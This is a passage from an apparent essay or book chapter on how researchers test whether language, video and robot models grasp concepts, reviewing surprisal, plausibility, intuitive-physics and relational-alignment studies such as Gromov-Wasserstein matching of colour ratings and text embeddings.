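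To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to change one thing at a time. Take a model that defines "slant rhyme" correctly and then misjudges some pairs of words:

| Change | Concept missing | Slip | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the identical question 20 times | Same errors each time | Errors come and go | Same errors each time |
| Reword the question, keep the pairs | Errors stay | Error rate stays about the same | Errors change with the wording |
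| Keep the wording, use new pairs | Errors wherever the model's rule differs from ours | Scattered errors | Errors continue under the bad wording |
| Allow more working and a check | Little improvement | Fewer errors | Little improvement |

Neither of the two large studies quite does this. The Potemkin study mostly didn't repeat or reword its questions. Humanity's First Exam repeats every question, but its variants can change the wording, the example and the right answer together. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and had little trouble with the other three questions. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the words or the picture caused the failures.

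Questions with pictures need one more condition, in which the model gets a written list of the mugs that says whether each one is steaming. If it now counts correctly, its trouble was in seeing the mugs rather than understanding the words. People who can define the concept should take the same test, with different people getting different wordings, since they would remember a question they had just answered. Their results would also supply the human error rate that the Potemkin study lacks.

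## Do neural networks react to events as people do?

People judge each other by their reactions as well as their answers. If someone calls out "Fire!" and then walks into the flames, the call is weak evidence that they mean what we mean by the word. An experimenter can watch a vervet climb a tree or time an infant's gaze. Most neural networks have no body to watch, so researchers use other measures, such as the probability that a language model gives to a continuation, a video model's error in predicting what comes next, or the change in a model's description of a scene after an event. If the network controls a robot, they can also watch what the robot does. These measures don't always agree, even for the same model.

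### What a word's probability measures

A language model that has read "baking a cake inside" gives a probability to everything that might follow. The surprisal of a continuation $w$ is minus the logarithm of its probability:

$$S(w \mid \text{context}) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

If "an oven" has a probability of 1/4, its surprisal is 2 bits. If "a freezer" has a probability of 1/1,000, its surprisal is about 10 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so the gap of 8 bits means that the freezer was about 250 times less probable. (This is the same quantity as the penalty in a language model's training, except that the earlier example used natural logarithms.)

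In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) gave 70 such half-sentences to models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. Each had a probable ending (an oven), an improbable one (an airfryer), an impossible one (a freezer) and an inconceivable one (a sigh). Average surprisal rose from each kind to the next. A program that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text couldn't separate the four kinds, so the networks had learned more than which words tend to appear next to each other. The inconceivable endings were also more common phrases overall, which should have lowered their surprisal.

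People and models differed on the least likely events. When Hu and colleagues asked people how likely each event was, from 0 to 100, the impossible events averaged 5.0 and the inconceivable ones 4.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The models' surprisal kept rising from the impossible events to the inconceivable ones. Nobody will bake a cake in a freezer or in a sigh, but somebody might well write about baking one in a freezer. Surprisal measures how improbable a piece of text is, which depends only partly on how improbable the event is.

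### Laptops that buy teachers

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested models on pairs of sentences that contain the same words in different roles. "The laptop bought the teacher" describes something impossible, while "The boy tutored the nanny" is only unlikely. A model got a pair right if it gave the more plausible version the higher probability, so a model that guessed would get half the pairs right on average.

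| Pair | People | Five language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher buys laptop / laptop buys teacher | 100% | 93–98% |
| Nanny tutors boy / boy tutors nanny | 95% | 74–84% |

Humans scored 100% partly because the researchers excluded anyone who didn't rate the sensible laptop sentences clearly above the others. Each human score also pools ratings from at least 18 people. But the models' scores drop much more than people's on the second row, which is hard to explain by how Kauf and colleagues chose their raters.

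In the laptop pairs, the possible sentence is also the typical one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tests pairs in which the possible sentence is unlikely and the impossible one contains a word more closely related to the context. An explorer could conceivably give a car a parking ticket and a brake could not, but "brake" has more to do with cars. On pairs like this, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. In one family of models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), accuracy did not rise above chance at any size or at any point in training.

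This looks like GPT-3's trouble with the dead woman who went to work, where a familiar association outweighed what the words implied. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately used models trained only to predict text and never asked them whether brakes issue parking tickets, so the result doesn't show that the models would answer yes. They also tested only one kind of impossible event, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that language models' internal states separate impossible events from merely improbable ones better than their output probabilities do, so the probabilities may understate what a model has learned.

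Newer models do fairly well when asked how plausible an event is. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) had models and eight people judge events such as catching a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field. A goalie doing this is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. But on the "somewhat implausible" events, the best model was right only 57% of the time. People also disagreed most about events near the boundary between plausible and implausible, so some of the model's errors may be on events with no clear right answer.

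### When the predictable word is the odd one

People don't always find the most predictable word the easiest to read. If a story says that Mary is a surprising person and then that she dug a hole with a shovel, readers slow down towards the end of the sentence, as if waiting for the point. They read more easily if she dug it with a fork. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested whether language models show this reversal.

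Calling Mary surprising made "fork" more probable, but "shovel" remained the more probable word, and the same was true of the other kinds of context Liu and colleagues tried. They point out that this is almost unavoidable, because a surprising person might dig with a fork, a hairbrush or a frying pan. The model has to divide its probability among all of them, so no single odd tool is likely to become more probable than the shovel. Readers can't predict the fork either, but they have no trouble with it when they read it.

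Surprisal at a single word is therefore a poor measure of this reaction. When the researchers let the models finish the sentences, the endings became more varied and less typical in contexts that called for news. Models that reason before answering also showed the human reversal when asked for a judgment, but only if the context contained an explicit cue such as the word "surprising". People also pick up on subtler cues, such as somebody bothering to send a text message about the price of socks.

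A test in Turkish had a similar result. Some Turkish sentences leave open which of two nouns a clause describes, and readers decide using their knowledge of what usually happens. In *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026), changing the plausibility of the two readings shifted native speakers' choices by 38.9 percentage points. The probabilities of three language models shifted by smaller amounts and less consistently, and one model's shifted in the wrong direction.

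So models have looked more like people when they answer questions than when experimenters measure their probabilities. But the models that answered questions were mostly newer or trained to reason, and nobody has varied the model and the method of measurement separately across these tasks.

### Keeping track of the key

Events also change where things are. If someone takes the key out of a box that held nothing else, we know without being told that the box is now empty. In 2023 Kim and Schuster tested whether language models can keep track of such changes, using lists of boxes and their contents followed by instructions such as moving a glass from one box to another. Models trained only on text failed, even with 175 billion parameters. The first to succeed was GPT-3.5, whose training had included a lot of computer code. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes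 such models' ability on this test as real but limited, and notes that training on code helps considerably.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, objected that moving things between numbered boxes is more like running a program than reading, and that nobody had given the task to people. They wrote templates for short, readable stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, and asked 48 people and a range of models where an object had ended up.

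When asked to name the place, people were right 87% of the time in the simplest stories and 65% of the time when three objects moved among three places. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were nearly perfect throughout. A much smaller model, with 410 million parameters, reached the human level when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the right and wrong places. Swapping the objects for made-up words or absurd things made little difference, so the models' answers didn't just reflect where things are usually kept, such as milk in the fridge.

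The comparison favours the models, however. People had 40 seconds to read a story and then answered from memory, while a language model can still use every word of the story as it answers. A person with the page open would surely do better than 65%. The question was also easier than Kim and Schuster's in one respect, because the last place mentioned along with the key may often be the answer, whereas working out what a box contains requires combining every move into or out of it.

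This study also reverses the pattern from the plausibility tests, because asking one small model underestimated what it had kept track of. The model, the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions, gave the right place the higher probability 78% of the time but named it only 55% of the time when asked.

### Surprise at a video

A video model's reaction is easier to compare with an infant's. In a violation-of-expectation test, the model gets two matched videos, one of which contains something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. The model predicts each video a little way ahead. The experimenter measures how far the prediction is from what happens, and subtracts:

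$$\text{surprise score} = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}$$

If the average error is 0.42 for the impossible video and 0.38 for the possible one, the score is 0.04. Any positive score counts as correct, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran this test on V-JEPA, a network from Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA is trained to predict hidden pieces of ordinary videos. One part of the network turns the video into a more compact list of numbers, and another part predicts that list for the hidden piece instead of its pixels, so the network doesn't have to predict every leaf on a tree.

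V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys test set, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Three other models did only slightly better than untrained networks: VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are language models that take video as input. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on about a week of video did better than chance on IntPhys.

The comparison with untrained networks matters because the videos can contain cues that reveal the answer. On GRASP's videos about whether an object has support, networks with random weights scored 58%. A smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on these videos, but it showed no clear gain over untrained networks on GRASP's tests of collisions, solidity or constant colour. Because the language models can't output a prediction error, the researchers tested them differently, by showing them both videos and asking which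 was impossible.

It is debatable whether this is a behavioural test. Although V-JEPA's predictions are its output, they are predictions of its own internal numbers, so the experimenter measures surprise on a scale set by the network. VideoMAEv2 predicts pixels, which the experimenter can compare with the actual ones.

### A harder set of videos

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, built more realistic scenes in which a moving camera often takes objects out of view for longer. Each scene has four videos. In one, a silver ball rolls down a path, hits a brick and bounces off. In another, the ball passes straight through the brick. The other two have no brick, so rolling straight on is now possible and changing direction is not. A model that is always more surprised when a ball changes direction gets the pair without the brick right and the pair with it wrong.

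| System | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos (predicts a compressed video) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (answers a question) | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | | 96.4% |

Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result, so these figures are on the high side. V-JEPA's score fell from 98% to 54%, which means that its success with a ball and a screen did not carry over to a moving camera and a cluttered yard. In Armstrong's terms, its surprise was a good signal of impossible events only in a narrow set of environments. All these systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

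### Surprised at what?

A model's prediction error could also be higher for the impossible video for a reason unrelated to the impossibility. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, therefore marked when and where each violation becomes visible, and compared the prediction error in that region with the error over the whole picture.

Xu and Cai tried this on a network trained with recordings from cameras on infants' heads. Early in its training, the two ways of scoring disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs of videos. For 24 of these, the network made larger errors in the right region, but errors elsewhere outweighed them. For the other 19, it passed when the whole picture was scored, even though its errors were no larger in the region of the violation. This network was a poor test case, since it got fewer than half the pairs right either way. More worryingly, another network trained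 on infants' recordings scored about 80% on videos about whether objects move continuously, but only 54% when they counted just the region of the violation. On the same videos, the score of one of the large V-JEPA models rose from about 68% to 73%.

Surprise can also be higher for a possible event than for an impossible one. An object that vanishes may leave an empty patch of floor, which is easier to predict than an object that keeps rolling. Xu and Cai suggest that something like this explains why several networks' surprise was higher for a possible event in one of their examples, though they haven't tested it.

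Tests on other kinds of network also try to separate a reaction to broken physics from a reaction to a change in the picture. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a network that consistently showed more surprise when an object jumped to a random place, and also reports tests in which an object abruptly changed colour. The colour change is a useful comparison because a jump changes the picture as well as breaking a law of physics. *LikePhys* (2025) tests networks that generate video by removing noise. It adds the same noise to a physically possible video and an impossible one in a similar visual style, then checks which the network restores with less error. Matching the style keeps a network's bias towards certain visual styles from deciding the result.

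### Who brought what to whom

To react properly to an event, one has to know who did what. "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" has the same words as "The director brought the equipment to the cameraman", but a different person ends up with the equipment. In *When word order matters* (eLife, 2025; revised May 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki had 30 people read 108 sentences in a brain scanner. Many of the sentences shared most of their words but differed in structure.

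The scanner part of the study compares internal patterns rather than behaviour. For each pair of sentences, the researchers computed how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar the language models' internal numbers were, then correlated the two sets of similarities. They did the same for a simple average of the words' meanings, which ignores word order, and for a program that explicitly stores who plays which role. In a separate experiment, 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

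| Source of similarities (pairs sharing most of their words) | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the words, order ignored | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Language models' internal numbers | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Program that stores roles | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate the pairs | | 0.84 |

In the brain comparison, the language models did better than the average of the words but worse than the program that stores roles. They treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. However, all the correlations with brain activity were small, and the correlation for people's own ratings was almost exactly zero, so a poor match with brain activity is weak evidence that a machine doesn't share our meanings.

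Only the last row compares behaviour with behaviour, and there GPT-4 matched people more closely than anything else in the study did. The program that stores roles relied on GPT-4 to work out the roles in each sentence. Fodor and colleagues say that their results don't show a failure to represent roles. The results suggest that language models combine this information differently from the brain, but the models could still be using it correctly. Rating similarity is an indirect test, and it would be simpler to ask who has the equipment now.

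### Controlling a robot

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had language models control a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the firm reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 test episodes.

V-JEPA's 62% on InfLevel was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. A robot that moved at random would hardly ever finish a household task, so a similar score on such tasks is far stronger evidence that a model connects its instructions with what happens around the robot. A total score doesn't show whether a model mastered some tasks and failed the rest, or completed each task only some of the time. In the second case, its failures would look more like slips.

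A robot's failures are harder to interpret than wrong answers to a question. If a model fails to make a robot pick up a cup, it may have misunderstood the task, misjudged where the cup was, or known what to do but moved the arm badly. One way to separate these causes is to vary how much of the movement the model controls. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models several robot bodies, including a real four-legged one, with controls ranging from direct motor commands to higher-level instructions. If a model fails with motor commands but succeeds when it can order the robot to pick up the cup, its difficulty was in moving the arm.

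Another way to test this is to study a model that acts without a body. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-6 Astra playing unfamiliar games while keeping notes on objects, their coordinates, the rules and its unfinished plans. An experimenter can compare such notes with the moves to see whether the model acts on its own description of what has just happened.

### Is describing an event the same as reacting to it?

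When a glass tips over, saying "the water will run off the table" and reaching for a cloth seem to draw on the same expectation, and either would usually convince us that a person has it. A machine may do one without the other. A model can produce the sentence because people have often written about spilled water, without locating this glass or this table. To wipe up the water, a robot has to find the puddle. Successful action is therefore better evidence that a robot's words are linked to the events in front of it. Failing to act well is weaker evidence against such a link than a bad description is, because people can understand juggling without being able to do it.

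Acting correctly isn't enough either. A sprinkler reacts to a fire more reliably than many people do, but nobody thinks it has the concept of fire. It has only one response, so we can't tell whether it is responding to fire, heat or just a melted seal. A robot that always catches falling objects raises the same doubt.

Pilley and Reid ruled out fixed responses in Chaser by using several commands for each toy. An experimenter could likewise tell the robot to catch a falling cup but step back from a falling knife, then swap the two instructions. The falling cup looks the same each time, but the right reaction changes, so the robot must combine the words with the event to react correctly. Passing this test wouldn't show that the model cares whether the cup breaks.

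## Can two systems of concepts be matched by their relations alone?

Telling a robot to catch a cup tests a few concepts at a time. Researchers can also test a whole system of concepts at once, without relying on shared words. This method, called relational alignment, matches two agents' concepts by comparing the similarities within each system. Suppose that every pair of colours is as similar for another agent as it is for us, with red close to orange, for example, and blue far from it. That pattern may be enough to work out which of the agent's concepts corresponds to which of ours.

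### Three concepts, six matchings

Suppose a person rates red and orange as 2 apart, red and blue as 3 apart, and orange and blue as 4 apart. Another agent has three colour signals, "ba", "di" and "ko". It rates di and ko as 2 apart, ba and di as 3 apart, and ba and ko as 4 apart. There are six ways to pair the signals with the colours. For each pairing, we can add up the squared differences between the agent's three distances and the person's.

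| Red | Orange | Blue | Agent's distances, in the person's order | Mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| di | ko | ba | 2, 3, 4 | 0 |
| di | ba | ko | 3, 2, 4 | 2 |
| ko | di | ba | 2, 4, 3 | 2 |
| ko | ba | di | 4, 2, 3 | 6 |
| ba | di | ko | 3, 4, 2 | 6 |
| ba | ko | di | 4, 3, 2 | 8 |

Only the first matching fits exactly. We can infer that "di" stands for red without being told, because it is the only signal at distances 2 and 3 from the other two.

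If the person and the agent had both rated every pair as 3 apart, all six matchings would have fitted exactly, and we could not have told which was right. If the distances had been 2, 3 and 3, two of the six would have fitted. So the method needs similarities that are uneven enough to distinguish each concept from the others.

### With labels and without them

Researchers more often start with the labels known and correlate the similarities between items in one system with those in the other, as in the brain-scanner study of word order. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis. It measures how well the two patterns agree overall, but as Zinszer et al. (2016) point out, it doesn't show which item in one corresponds to which item in the other.

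In relational alignment, the researchers hide the labels and look for the best matching. They uncover the labels only to calculate what they call the matching rate, the share of items matched to their own counterparts.

The two methods can give very different results. Suppose two systems both put fruits near fruits and tools near tools, but arrange the individual fruits and tools differently. Their distances would correlate strongly, because the gap between the groups dominates, but you couldn't use those distances to match pears with pears and apples with apples. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, cite a case in which the correlation was 0.95 and the individual items didn't match at all.

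### How the matching works

Ten concepts already have more than 3.6 million possible matchings, so trying them all soon becomes hopeless. Gromov-Wasserstein matching searches for a good one by minimising

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance between our concepts $i$ and $j$, $D'_{kl}$ is the distance between the agent's concepts $k$ and $l$, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the strength of the link between $i$ and $k$ in the matching. If the matching links red to di and orange to ko, the sum compares our distance between red and orange with the agent's distance between di and ko. Links can be partial, so red may at first be linked half to di and half to ba.

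1. Write down both tables of distances and scale each to run from 0 to 1.
2. Start with random links.
3. For every possible link, such as red to di, calculate how badly the distances would disagree if the other current links were right.
4. Treat these figures as costs, find the set of links with the lowest total cost, and return to step 3 until the links stop changing.
5. Repeat from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest mismatch, because a single run can get stuck on a poor matching that no small change improves.

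We then match each of our concepts with the agent's concept it is most strongly linked to. Step 4 is slow for large systems. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a network that learns the matching penalties, so one round is enough and it can place new items without starting over.

### Why bigger systems can be easier

Jerry Fodor argued that if the meaning of a concept depends on all the other concepts a person has, then two people who know different things would seem to share no concepts. In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, the psychologists Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) replied that Joan's concept of a mushroom can correspond to John's if the two have matching places among each person's other concepts, even if only Joan knows that mushrooms grow from spores.

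Goldstone and Rogosky's program, ABSURDIST, gives every possible link between a concept in one system and a concept in the other a strength between 0 and 1. A link gets stronger when its concepts are about as far from those of other strong links in one system as in the other. It gets weaker when there are other strong links to either of its concepts. Goldstone and Rogosky tested the program on random points in a plane, with a slightly shifted copy of the points as the second system. With shifts of about 0.3%, it matched all the points less than half the time when there were three, 74% of the time with five, and 92% with 15.

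Fifteen points are easier to match than three, despite having 1.3 trillion possible matchings, because each point has 14 distances to identify it instead of two. But this advantage is fragile. With shifts of 0.6%, the program matched all 15 points only 17% of the time, and two people's concepts surely differ by more than 0.6%.

Giving the program one correct link helps a great deal. In another test with 15 points, the program got 31% of the links right by itself. When the researchers supplied a correct link, the figure rose far above 35.6%, the most it could have reached if the link had helped only that one point. It rose so much because each correct link helps to determine others.

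Around the same time, Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell trained networks to classify colours by name and compared the distances between the networks' internal patterns. The method worked even when the networks received the colours in different forms or had different numbers of units. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, quotes their conclusion that individuals with different "sensory organs" may represent the world in similar ways. However, Laakso and Cottrell knew which pattern belonged to which colour, so they didn't have to find the matching.

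Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, asked whether everyday data contain enough structure to match concepts without labels. They built one system of concepts from text, one from photographs and one from sound recordings. In each, a concept was an embedding, a list of numbers that places it near concepts that appear in similar contexts. They took many matchings of varying accuracy between the systems and checked whether, under the more accurate ones, the distances between concepts in one system agreed better with those in the other.

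| Concepts in text and photographs | Correlation between accuracy and agreement of distances |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

With ten concepts, agreement between the distances was almost useless as a guide to the right matching. With 300 it was an excellent guide, although some wrong matchings still produced higher agreement than the right one. If the word "fox" were related to other words in texts as pictures of rabbits are related to other pictures, the best-fitting matching would attach "fox" to pictures of rabbits. Mix-ups between similar concepts are especially hard to detect, because swapping two concepts from the same group, such as pear and apple, reduced the agreement by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts from different groups, such as pear and violin.

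Small systems aligned better when they used words that children learn early instead of random words, and also when Roads and Love added sound as a third system. Children may therefore start with concepts that are fairly easy to align. But Roads and Love showed only that the relations contain the information needed to match the systems. They left open how a child or computer could search the possible matchings of 300 concepts, a number with 615 digits.

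Most of their photographs also came with labels listing what was in them, so the image system already contained human categories. The researchers still got fairly good alignment with a network that had learned from pixels without labels. Later researchers have matched small sets of images and words without paired examples, and *MIRROR* (2026) uses Gromov-Wasserstein matching to transfer relations between concepts from language to images.

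### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita and colleagues used the method to compare people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their data, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness rated pairs of colours from a set of 93 by how different the two colours looked. The models also rated every pair, but they received each colour as a hex code, a string of characters that gives the amounts of red, green and blue. The study is a behavioural test because it uses only the ratings.

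The researchers also calculated distances with two simple formulas. One measures the difference in the amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), and the other is a standard measure of how different two colours look (LAB). If a formula had matched people as well as GPT-4 did, GPT-4 might just have been doing the same arithmetic on the codes.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation, labels known | Matching rate, labels hidden |
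| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Guessing would correctly match about one of the 93 colours, or 1.1%. GPT-4 matched 85, far more than chance would explain. GPT-3.5 matched only 11, though it often paired a colour with a similar one. GPT-4 was larger and had also been trained on images, so we can't tell which of these differences explains its better result. Its matching rate was slightly lower when it was given patches of colour instead of codes.

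A low matching rate is much harder to interpret than a high one. The LAB formula correlated with people's ratings nearly as well as GPT-4 did, yet it matched only four colours. Evidently, a modest change in the distances can make the best matching nearly all wrong instead of nearly all right. The colour-blind group matched only seven colours, but they learned "red" from the same speakers as everyone else, and it would be strange to conclude that the word refers to something different when they use it. So two agents' colour words can refer to the same things even when their similarities do not align.

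### Translation without a dictionary

Languages can be matched in a similar way. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that word embeddings from different languages have similar shapes, and used a small dictionary to learn how to convert one language's embeddings into the other's. Later methods did without the dictionary. According to *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), most of them also use other clues, such as how common a word is or whether it appears in both languages, so their success doesn't come from relations alone.

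Zinszer and colleagues scanned the brains of Chinese and English speakers as they read words in their own languages, then aligned the structure of the two groups' brain responses. According to *Semantic Structural Alignment of Neural Representational Spaces Enables Translation*, this was enough to translate words from one language into the other.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went from words to whole passages of text. Different embedding models assign such different numbers to the same passage that nobody can compare them directly. Jha and colleagues gave their system, vec2vec, a million passages embedded by one model and a million other passages embedded by a second model, so it never saw the same passage in both forms. They trained it to meet several demands at once:

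- A translated embedding should look like a real one from the second model, as judged by another network trained to spot fakes.
- Translating an embedding there and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between passages.

They then translated new embeddings and checked whether the nearest real embedding belonged to the same passage. Three of the models were so closely related that it almost always did even without translation, so only pairs of models from different families can show whether the translation works.

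| Test, models from different families | Right passage found |
| --- | --- |
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on images and text | 0–72% |

A random guess would pick the right tweet one time in 800, and the right text in the other tests one time in 8,192, so the success on ordinary text is remarkable. On medical records, the result depended heavily on which two models were used. The CLIP test used only CLIP's embeddings of text, so it doesn't show that vec2vec can match a description to a picture.

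Plain Gromov-Wasserstein matching failed on these pairs, even though Jha and colleagues included the right answers among its candidates. It matched almost no passages correctly and ranked the right one between 2,660th and 3,890th on average, compared with about 4,096th for random guessing. Removing vec2vec's requirement to preserve similarities also ruined its translations, but so did removing either of its other main parts. It is hard to tell from these results alone how much vec2vec's success depended on the relations.

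Dar's simpler method is better evidence that relations can be enough. It sorts each model's embeddings into about 20 clusters and matches the cluster centres using only the similarities among centres within each model. It then describes each passage by its closeness to each matched centre and uses these descriptions to form rough pairs of passages from the two models. From these pairs it finds a transformation close to a rotation, which leaves distances unchanged, and then refines it. Across the same models, it found the right passage 96% to 100% of the time and took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics chip. If a near-rotation is enough, the two models must arrange ordinary text in almost the same shape. Dar suspects that Gromov-Wasserstein matching might also have worked if it had started from a few stable landmarks.

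### Smells, sounds and movements

Two systems can match well on some features of a concept and poorly on others. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. Because the labels were known, the study did not test relational alignment. Models agreed with people most on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, such as how pleasant something is. They agreed less on sensory features, such as how much people experience a thing by smell, and least on motor features, such as how much people use their hands with it.

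Models whose training included images were closer to people on features related to vision. This would be expected if text leaves out part of what people know about how things look, but these models were also newer than the text-only models.

GPT-4 did well with colours even though they are also sensory, but that task was different. A hex code describes a colour completely, and people have written a lot about which colours look alike, while few people write down how much they use their feet on a ladder. All these models are old by now, so the size of the gap may have changed.

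### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection of things can have any structure, provided there are enough of them.

We can define a relation on which a spoon and a bishop are 2 apart, the spoon and the planet Neptune 3, and the bishop and Neptune 4. Under this relation, the three have the same structure as red, orange and blue in the earlier example. So if somebody says only that a person's three colour concepts match three things in the world under some relation or other, we learn only that the world contains at least three things. We use the same freedom to choose a relation in the permutation argument, when we reinterpret "chases" to cover a different pair of animals.

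This is a serious problem if we may choose the relation after seeing the pattern. In the colour study, the relation was how different two colours are, and each side had rated this before the matching began, so nobody could choose the relation afterwards. Whether the ratings are compatible with one matching or many is therefore a matter of fact.

Whether two systems of concepts can be matched by their relations alone depends on how rich and how asymmetrical the structure is. Twelve hues spaced evenly around a wheel would fit onto themselves in 24 ways, because the wheel can be turned or flipped. Similarity ratings could then never show whether the agent's red was our red or our green. People's judgements of colour similarity are much less regular. If they had been as even as the wheel, GPT-4's 85 correct matches would have been extremely unlikely.

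So the reply works for two sets of ratings, but less well when one of the systems is the world itself, because nobody has a table of how far apart rabbits, foxes and grass really are. Their weights would give one table, their ancestry a second and their diets a third. Someone has to choose between these tables, or argue, as Lewis did, that some properties are more natural than others and that this settles which table to use.

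A rich structure doesn't help with Quine's original question either. Calvo Garzon proposes that "gavagai" could refer to 99% of a rabbit, still attached to the rest. This avoids the problem of Evans's brown rabbit with the white tail, because the tail is far less than 99% of the animal, so "white" can keep its usual meaning. He then imagines one network trained on the native sentences, one on English sentences about white rabbits and white cats, and one on sentences about white 99% rabbit parts and white 99% cat parts. "White" would be related to the other words in the same way in all three, so comparing the networks' distances couldn't show which English translation was right. Nobody has trained these networks, but the prediction is plausible, since the strange reading changes every animal word in the same way.

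### From another representation to the world

Two systems can match each other perfectly without either being connected to anything outside itself. Goldstone and Rogosky say their program can show that Joan's concept corresponds to John's, but not which things in the world the two concepts correspond to.

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks, tastes and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. A person there could have exactly the same internal states as a person here, so their concepts would align perfectly. Putnam argued that the two people's words for water would still refer to different stuff. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) accordingly separates weak reference, a match to some other representation of the world, from strong reference, a match to the world itself.

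A match also doesn't show what each system is responding to. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues raise this problem for comparisons of similarity patterns between brains and networks. With Armstrong's black cats and white dogs, one system could sort the pictures by animal and another by colour, and their similarity patterns would still match.

The obvious remedy is to anchor some of the concepts with outside evidence. Goldstone, Feng and Rogosky (2005), in *Connecting concepts to the world and each other*, combined such evidence with the relations between concepts. A tester could do this with a vision-language model by first checking which photographs it calls "lemon" and "strawberry". The tester could then use the relations to predict which of the model's other concepts corresponds to our "orange", and check the prediction with a photograph of an orange. Neuroscientists have used shared stimuli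 for a similar purpose. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, they aligned people's brain responses to black-and-white images and then tested whether colour information carried over from one brain to another.

### How much comes from people's own writing?

GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of text written by people who can see colours. Some of that text states that crimson is close to scarlet, and a good deal of it probably discusses hex codes. The prompt in the colour study also began by stating that people had described the colours, so the model may have been predicting a typical person's answer. Kawakita and colleagues point out that their participants came from an English-speaking region and that the models had presumably learned mostly from English.

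The match is therefore not independent evidence that two minds arrived at the same view of colour. The overlap between two copies of GPT-5 that had never talked to each other also came largely from shared training. The embedding models in Jha and colleagues' study had all learned from human text too, and the study's hypothesis covers only networks trained on the same kind of data for the same kind of task.

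To test how much this explanation accounts for, a researcher could ask the model for similarities that nobody has written about, such as those between newly made smells, and give it only chemical formulas. The researcher could also train a small model on text without the passages that compare colours, and see whether the matching rate drops.

Still, people can legitimately learn similarities from other people's words. Roads and Love mention that people blind from birth organise what they know, including visual information, in much the same way as sighted people. A blind woman who knows that orange lies between red and yellow probably learned it from conversation. She can use the word "orange" to talk about the same colour as everyone else, but she would have to ask somebody which of two shirts was orange.

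## Does passing such tests show understanding?

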